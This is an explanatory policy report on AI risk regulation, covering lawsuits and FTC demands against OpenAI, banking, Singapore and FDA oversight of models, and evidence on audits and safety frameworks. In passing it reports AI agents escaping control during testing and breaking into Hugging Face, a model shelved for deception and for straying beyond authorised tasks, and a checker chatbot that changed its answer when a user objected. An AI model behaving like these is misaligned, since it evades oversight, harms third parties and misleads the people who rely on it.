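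On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a community shares. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices.

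The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, a subpoena revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had, which matters for any system based on self-reporting. Part of the difference might come from how the two sides define an incident, and a court may have to examine that.

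OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

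California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 testing incidents, the penalties would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million people who had read a misleading statement, the penalties would come to $5 billion.

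A lawsuit under general law can reach conduct that legislators didn't anticipate, but it gives developers little advance guidance. A company can check whether an incident meets SB 53's definition much more easily than it can predict when a badly isolated test becomes a public nuisance. A ruling could also take years, while companies keep running similar tests.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

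No federal law required OpenAI to report the break-in to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC can still investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the FTC's inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents.

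On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI organisations. These details come from Axios's source, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

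The request for marketing materials shows how this approach differs from the EU's. The AI Office can ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment was good enough, while the FTC, in a deception case, would ask whether OpenAI told customers anything false about its safety. A company that had made no claims about safety would be harder to accuse of deception, though the FTC could still argue that its practices were unfair.

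The FTC usually issues an order when a company first violates its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, with civil penalties if the company later breaks the order. Through a settlement, the agency could require OpenAI to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments for years. This would impose risk management on the company without Congress having to pass an AI law.

### Cooperation or early sanctions

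A regulator that depends on companies for information has good reason to be patient. If the AI Office fined OpenAI heavily for an incident that OpenAI had reported, other developers might report less, especially while the legal threshold is unclear. The Code includes a statement, meant to reassure developers, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Cooperation may also fix a problem sooner, since a developer could agree to binding commitments on test security within months but might contest a fine in court for years.

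The weakness of this approach is that companies can learn to offer friendly meetings and vague promises. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every available power, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems have already attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The events of the autumn support both requests, since OpenAI's voluntary documents had not satisfied the AI Office and other companies are watching what happens next.

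Regulators can enforce a law early without imposing fines right away. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

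The choice also affects whether a developer reports an incident. Suppose a company discovers a break-in that outsiders have a 20% chance of uncovering. Reporting it would cost the company €10 million in fines and delays. Hiding it would cost €30 million if it came out, or €6 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent.

The regulator can change that result in several ways:

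| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10 million | 20% × €30 million = €6 million |
| Waive most of the penalty for prompt reports | €2 million | €6 million |
| Triple the penalty for hiding incidents | €10 million | 20% × €90 million = €18 million |
| Double the chance of detection | €10 million | 40% × €30 million = €12 million |

Regulators can therefore combine leniency and severity by applying them to different conduct. A company that promptly reports an incident and answers questions fully should usually get a chance to correct the problem before being fined. One that conceals incidents or misleads investigators should face a large fine, even for a first offence. The EU's maximum fine is high enough for this, but California's $1 million limit is too low, because a company with a 20% chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most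 $200,000 for failing to report an incident.

A company shouldn't receive this leniency twice for the same failure. For the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission could reasonably open a formal investigation, seek binding commitments on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests, and reserve fines for false answers or broken commitments. It should also publish a clearer threshold for serious incidents that includes dangerous near misses, since it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to meet a duty that lawyers still disagree about.

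## How banking and medical device regulators supervise AI risk

Bank supervisors and medical device regulators were overseeing statistical models and software long before the AI Act. They work more closely with firms than the EU's AI Office does, which deals with model developers largely through documents and written questions. Bank examiners follow a large bank throughout the year, and a device manufacturer goes back to its regulator when it wants to make an important change.

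### Model risk management in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look like money laundering. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

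SR 11-7 dealt with two problems: a model can be wrong, and people can misuse a model that is right. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which applicants for personal loans will default. Under SR 11-7, the bank would manage it as follows:

- **Inventory.** The bank lists the model alongside every other model that it uses, is developing or has recently retired.
- **Tiering.** The guidance asked for more rigorous checks on models that matter more, and banks usually responded by sorting their models into tiers. The loan model belongs near the top, well above one that predicts how much cash a branch will need.
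- **Independent validation.** People who neither built the model nor use it examine its theory and data, and compare its predictions with what happened.
- **Monitoring.** The bank keeps checking whether the model still works as customers and markets change, and reviews it at least once a year.
- **Effective challenge.** The people who criticise the model need the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get them fixed.

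Lending suits this treatment because results arrive quickly. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank expects 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 230. If 260 borrowers default, the validators know something has changed, though they still have to work out whether the model is out of date or a recession has hit everyone. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as employers using the CV-screening tool never learn how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

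Examiners could ask for a bank's model inventory, pick a model, read its validation report and criticise what was missing, even though SR 11-7 was not a law. Banks took such criticism seriously because examiners also rate how well a bank is managed.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main practices but gives banks more freedom in applying them. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but may also apply to smaller banks with unusually complex models.

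A bank now judges a model's "materiality", or how much it matters, by the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure might be the value of the loans the model affects. A model whose purpose is to help meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. If the business need is urgent, the bank can start using a model before validation, provided it considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

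The revised guidance also asks banks to consider risk across models. If the loan model and the model that sets the bank's capital rely on the same unemployment forecast, a forecast that is too low will make the bank lend too much and hold too little capital against the losses. Validators could miss this if they check each model separately.

The largest change is to enforcement. Under the guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated the loan model therefore has to show that this endangers the bank or breaks a law, which is harder than showing that a report is missing.

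The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision, so the bank has to choose its own controls for the agent. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information soon about how banks use AI, including both excluded types. Waiting for evidence is defensible, but in the meantime banks have less guidance for the AI systems that are least understood.

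Bank supervisors also define harm more narrowly than the AI Act does. "Model risk" means adverse financial consequences, so wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant matters mainly as lost business. Separate American laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including the appendix on legal compliance.

### Singapore's guidelines

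The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* specifies that this includes generative AI and agents.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from third parties, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

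Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains that, under the draft MAS published in November 2025, institutions would first identify where they use AI and keep an up-to-date inventory. They would then assess the materiality of each use, both before and after applying controls, on at least three dimensions: its impact, its complexity, and how much the institution relies on it.

A bank might use a vendor's general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about loans. If an employee reads every draft before sending it, the bank relies on the model only moderately. If the bank later lets the model reject loan applications, the model's impact and the bank's reliance on it both rise, and so does its materiality. The draft guidelines listed 12 areas for controls, including data quality, fairness, human oversight, testing, independent review before deployment, monitoring, and retiring the system. A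 bank could scale these controls to the risk. Under the final guidelines, institutions remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026), so the bank couldn't blame the vendor for a failure.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 by 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, while Sections 5 and 6 cover life cycle controls and staff capability. A bank should therefore have its inventory in place a year before the full set of controls. The draft had proposed giving institutions 12 months to meet all the sections, according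 to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

| | United States, revised guidance | Singapore, MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Included |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All financial institutions, in proportion to risk |
| AI from a vendor | The bank should validate and monitor it | The institution remains accountable for it |
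| Effect of ignoring the guidance | No criticism for that alone | No fine, but MAS may take it into account when it assesses the institution |

In 2024, MAS reviewed how major banks used AI and discussed the results with firms before drafting the guidelines. In March 2026, it published a handbook it had developed with a 24-member consortium that included banks and insurers. It plans to consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

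This closeness could make a regulator too accommodating, but the draft was still demanding for firms. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* found the draft generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but predicted that it would require major compliance work.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

Many companies' main safeguard for AI is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's decisions. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned how much this achieves and suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

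A loan officer who has to review 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, an officer who notices a quarter of the errors will still approve 9 of the 12 wrong recommendations. The officer may get the blame for them, despite having no power to hire more reviewers or turn the system off.

Since May 2024, the Bank of England has expected banks covered by its model risk principles to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk. This accountability doesn't catch errors by itself, but it gives the manager a reason to fund controls that do, such as automatic spending limits on an AI agent or a second check on a random sample of its decisions. Human review is also useful when the reviewer has enough time and can see more than the AI's recommendation.

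### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize most medical devices that use AI before companies can sell them. Most of these devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval. By 2025 the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,000 entries.

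Because 510(k) clearance relies on comparing a new device with an earlier one, small differences can add up over a series of devices. The same can happen under the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models.

Some software examines CT scans of the head and moves those with possible bleeding to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer keeps a risk file under ISO 14971, the device standard from which the EU's draft AI standard takes its steps. The file describes how a missed bleed could leave the scan in the ordinary queue, delay treatment, and cause brain damage. The main control is a human in the loop. A radiologist still reads every original scan, so a software error can delay the radiologist's diagnosis but doesn't replace it.

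ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a device's remaining risk against its medical benefit if the risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and can't practicably be reduced further. Article 9 of the AI Act has no such step. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to keep its risk management file current with complaints and other information from hospitals.

American device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Device law therefore covers many of the near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out.

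### One update under a change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is a poor fit for AI, which developers can improve by retraining it on new data every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, from December 2024, divides them into three parts:

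- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

In a hypothetical example, the FDA first clears the bleeding detector for two brands of scanner, on which it finds 90% of bleeds. The detector's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software for other brands, but it must still examine the same kind of scan, in adults, for the same purpose.

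A hospital buys a third brand of scanner, for which the plan allows use with extra monitoring. The monitoring soon shows the software finds only 82% of bleeds on these machines. The hospital scans 200 patients with bleeding a year on them, so 36 wait in the ordinary queue. The manufacturer adds the problem to its risk file, collects scans from the new machines and retrains the software. It then tests the retrained version on 500 scans with bleeding and 2,000 without, none of which it used for training.

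| Test in the plan | Limit | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found on the new scanner | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 87% | 92% (89% to 94%) | 91% (88% to 93%) |
| False alarms on scans without bleeding | At most 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Bleeds found on the old scanners | At least 88% | 90% | 90% |

The first version finds more bleeds but fails because its extra false alarms would push other urgent scans down the queue. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even if its engineers think the trade-off is worthwhile. The manufacturer retrains the software and tests it on new scans, so that it can't pass just because it was tuned to the old ones. The second version meets every limit. The manufacturer records both attempts, updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed, and releases the software. The number of patients with bleeding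 who wait in the ordinary queue falls from 36 to 18 a year.

The manufacturer needs a new submission if it later wants the software to examine children or look for blood clots, because both changes fall outside the plan. FDA inspectors can also check whether the manufacturer followed the protocol.

### Overlap with the EU AI Act

A bank in the EU that builds its own credit scoring model will have to follow both banking rules and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act reduces some of the duplication. A bank that complies with EU rules on internal governance is treated as meeting most of Article 17's quality management requirements, but not those on risk management, monitoring after release or reporting serious incidents. The national financial supervisors that already oversee banks normally enforce the Act's rules for these systems too.

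Banks had worried about conflicts between regulators. *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policy-maker's warning that the European Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's regulation of model risk. But in November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking and payments law.

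The two sets of rules still address different failures. A credit model could predict defaults accurately overall but reject many reliable borrowers who had taken time off work because of illness. A validator concerned only with the bank's losses might approve the model, but Article 9 requires the bank to address the risk to those borrowers' rights. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not financial regulators consider it useful, although it warns against relying too heavily on a system's output.

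The maker of the bleeding detector faces a similar overlap, because EU device law already requires risk management and usually an outside assessment. The AI Act lets the manufacturer combine the processes under the two laws. The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. If the manufacturer planned and documented a change at the first conformity assessment, it doesn't count as a substantial modification and so doesn't require a new assessment under the Act. The same change may still need approval under device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, much as legislators later did for machinery.

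### What carries over to general-purpose models

Inventories are the easiest practice to copy because a developer can make a list without first measuring any risk. The coding assistant's developer could record every place where the model runs, including internal tools and contractors' accounts, and the safeguards used in each. Checking the list regularly could reveal gaps like the one in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. An AI agent's entry could include its tools, its permissions, and the person responsible for it.

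AI developers can also use independent validation, but the validators need influence over decisions. The EU Code gives a developer's risk officer resources to argue for a delay but no veto over a release. Under the banking guidance, the people who challenge a model should have enough standing "to effect any change". A developer could apply this principle by requiring its validators' approval before a release and reporting any decision to overrule them to the board in writing.

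SB 53 leaves developers to decide which updates make a model "substantially modified", and pre-approved changes would help with that decision. For example, the coding assistant's developer and a regulator could agree that the model may use up to twice as much computing power per answer if its score on a hacking test stays within two points of the score of the version the regulator first reviewed.

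But such a plan works best for a product with a defined use. Retraining the bleeding detector can change which scans it flags, and the manufacturer can test for that. Training the coding assistant to fix bugs may also make it better at exploiting them, and may change how it behaves in tasks nobody thought to test. The regulator could pre-approve small changes to a chatbot's tone or speed with some confidence, but would have much less reason to pre-approve further training or new tools.

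General-purpose models also change too quickly for a bank's annual review cycle. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so a six-month validation of Fable 5 would have ended after Fable 5.1 came out. Developers would need to automate much of the validation and save their experts' time for changes in what the model can do.

Experience of past losses is the hardest thing to replace. The bank in the earlier example could tell within a year that 260 defaults were too many, but biological attacks are too rare to check an estimate this way. A validator can measure how often the coding assistant refuses dangerous requests, but a decade without an attack wouldn't confirm the developer's estimate of two extra deaths a year.

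## Whether risk management rules reduce harm

To find out whether risk management rules prevent harm, researchers have to compare firms under such a rule with similar firms outside it. Banks and device makers have followed these rules for years, but that alone doesn't prove the rules work. The best comparisons come from pollution control and food safety, where officials already count chemical releases and cases of food poisoning. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI, so the evidence there is mostly checks on whether companies produced the right documents and what they promised in them.

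### Pollution plans and fruit juice

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. The laws didn't prescribe a method or limit releases. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by more and were more likely to change production to create less waste. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals.

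The advantage appears to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Perhaps plants found the cheap improvements when they wrote their first plans and had few left to find later. Pounds released are also a rough measure of harm, because a plant could release 60,000 pounds less of a mild solvent but slightly more of a far more poisonous chemical.

Some of the improvement may have come from other state programmes. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) found that state pollution prevention programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11% to 15%, based on nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years. These programmes included technical advice, grants, awards, reporting fees and penalties for not reporting, but didn't order plants to pollute less. The fees and penalties reduced releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This is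 discouraging for AI, because regulators can rarely see from outside whether a developer has made its model safer.

A study of the juice industry measured harm more directly. In 2001, the FDA issued a rule requiring juice processors to write hazard-control plans like those of meat plants. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used federal records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 to estimate the rule's effect. It compared the change in illnesses from juice with the change in illnesses from comparable foods, a method called difference-in-differences. The study estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and found that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

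But the juice rule also required processors to treat juice so that levels of the most resistant dangerous microbe fell 100,000-fold. The study therefore supports combining a plan with a measurable target, but it can't show how much the plan would have achieved alone.

Other programmes did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Those whose customers had required an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures, and the factories assessed their own progress. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements members reported had happened before the programme began. A clean-up of Boston's Charles River worked, but largely because the government's goals led to more inspections and enforcement.

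Coglianese and Nash conclude that rules about management can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main protection. One participant at the conference they summarise estimated that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took managers nearly 100,000 hours a year. Several others thought the largest improvements needed heavy investment, which a requirement to plan would rarely produce on its own.

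### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared over the previous few years. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger from the duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems presented the work as finished without making clear to the ministry that it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

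Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look hard for dangers, so they treated the safety case as a document to complete. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to call such documents "risk cases" and keep them short, so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model is safe because millions of people have used it without a disaster.

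### Boeing's delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Bad data from a single sensor triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased the distance the MCAS software could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. They therefore misunderstood what the software could do, even though Boeing had a safety assessment for it.

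A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

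The FAA's own risk estimate did not prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. After the first crash, the agency's analysts calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had already warned pilots, and it judged the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on the software, so it let the aircraft keep flying.

The Nimrod and 737 MAX cases show how a risk file can fail, but not how often this happens, because public inquiries aren't held into safety cases that worked. Commercial flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. The lesson for AI is that a risk file can fail when the manufacturer assesses its own product and the people who should challenge it lack either the information or the will, as happened in both cases.

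### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied AI law that relies on audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

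The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers bought the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples, one might need an audit while the other would not, because it gave more weight to years of experience. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use of the tool and does not have to publish its reasons.

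Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Of the 391 employers, 18 published an audit. If half of the 391 used a tool covered by the law, about 9% of those users published an audit. If only the 18 used one, they all complied.

Nearly all the published audits reported results that met the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law gives employers some reason to withhold bad results. It doesn't prohibit using a biased tool, but a published audit could help an applicant sue under other laws. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

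The city's enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. The comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

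The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. The law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own, so enforcement depended on complaints from applicants. An applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected them won't complain, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they did their study.

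None of this shows whether discrimination rose or fell. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers can't find out under the present law because they don't know who uses the tools. The EU's rules should make this easier for officials, since a provider that exempts its own hiring tool must still register it.

### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published their reasons for all 780 scores. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it didn't mention, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

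| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best commitments | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Nine companies scored 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | The median score for measures against loss of control was 6% |
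| Governance | 20% | 75% | The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0% |

The large gap in governance is the easiest to close. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could create the same roles without new research. But even AI companies' best commitments on risk analysis are poor, which suggests that the methods may not exist yet.

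Some companies also weakened their frameworks between versions. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as a doubling of the pace of AI research, but later replaced the figure with vaguer wording. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its own actions, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company clearly explained the changes. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also judged some risks by comparison with the existing capabilities or safeguards of competitors' models, so a company could justify lower standards by pointing to a competitor's.

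A firm promise can score well even if it is badly designed, and a company can ignore it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Grading also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their study.

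Nobody has yet shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. OpenAI had the second-highest score, 33%, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One incident can't prove the scores are meaningless, particularly since companies with weaker frameworks may have missed or concealed similar incidents. The paper's 2026 revision doesn't settle the question either, because it still grades Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the version adopted in February 2026.

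### Software that checks compliance

Many smaller companies will first encounter the EU AI Act through a free online tool, where they describe their system to find out which rules apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They ran six hypothetical systems through the eight questionnaire-based tools, producing 48 reports, and checked which of 18 selected articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

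One of the six test systems screened CVs, as the vendor's does. Of the 12 tools, 10 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only 5 covered Article 9, the duty to manage risk, and only 4 covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to a user's answers, including one from the European Commission, covered Articles 9 to 15 in detail. A vendor could therefore learn that its CV screener is high-risk without learning that it has to estimate how many qualified women the screener rejects.

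The reports were also hard to act on. On average, 65% of their sentences contained wording that signalled doubt or a condition, though some caution is appropriate when the tool lacks facts. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its classification after the user objected.

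Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may give companies a false sense of compliance. They tested the tools but did not study companies' behaviour, so it is unknown how many users stop after the first answer. Their concern is still plausible, because one checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026 and none of the 12 tools appeared to check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

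### Does auditing reward good paperwork?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered an explanation for failures like these before there were AI laws. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors can seldom observe the quality of an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. Organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can examine. Some leave the real work unchanged and have a separate department produce the records. Others change the work to suit the audit and neglect what is hard to document.

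Suppose the coding assistant's testers have one week left before release. They could run 40 standard tests and file the results, or investigate a strange conversation in which the model seemed to hide what it was doing. A company that wants to satisfy an auditor will run the tests, because they will fill several pages of the model report. The investigation may find nothing, or it may find a problem that delays the release and creates legal risk once it is written down.

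Power further argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who expect blame after a disaster also manage the risk to their own reputations. They write what they can defend later and become less willing to state honest but uncertain judgements. A safety officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous may find it safer to write that tests revealed no significant concerns.

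Defenders of record-keeping reply that even a self-serving record can help an investigator later. Congress learned about the ten-second simulator test from Boeing's documents. Internal messages also helped prosecutors bring a criminal case, which Boeing settled in 2021 by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing comes from what the company told investigators. Without a duty to keep records, companies could more easily say they had never looked into a danger.

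Both arguments have merit, but they apply at different times. The records helped hold Boeing accountable only after 346 people had died. Enforcement can still prevent later accidents if companies expect it, but it also encourages what Wright and colleagues call "deliberate ignorance", where companies avoid learning or recording bad news. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying in advance some of the records companies must keep, such as every failed test and every decision to overrule a safety officer.

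Power's criticism is weakest where someone outside the company measures the result. If a juice processor keeps perfect records but sells contaminated juice, people will eventually fall ill, and health officials may trace the outbreak to the company. AI regulators could similarly test hiring tools by submitting matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. They have no such check for rare catastrophes, so they depend more on the documents that Power distrusts.

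### Has a required framework changed a release?

No study has shown that a legally required framework changed what a frontier developer did. The closest case so far is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

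This is good evidence that a developer's own standards can delay a valuable product, but much weaker evidence that the law can. OpenAI had many reasons to be careful that September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Customers might have avoided a deceptive model, a second incident would have strengthened the lawsuits against the company, and regulators in California and Brussels were already asking questions. A company with no legal duty to have a framework might have made the same decision.

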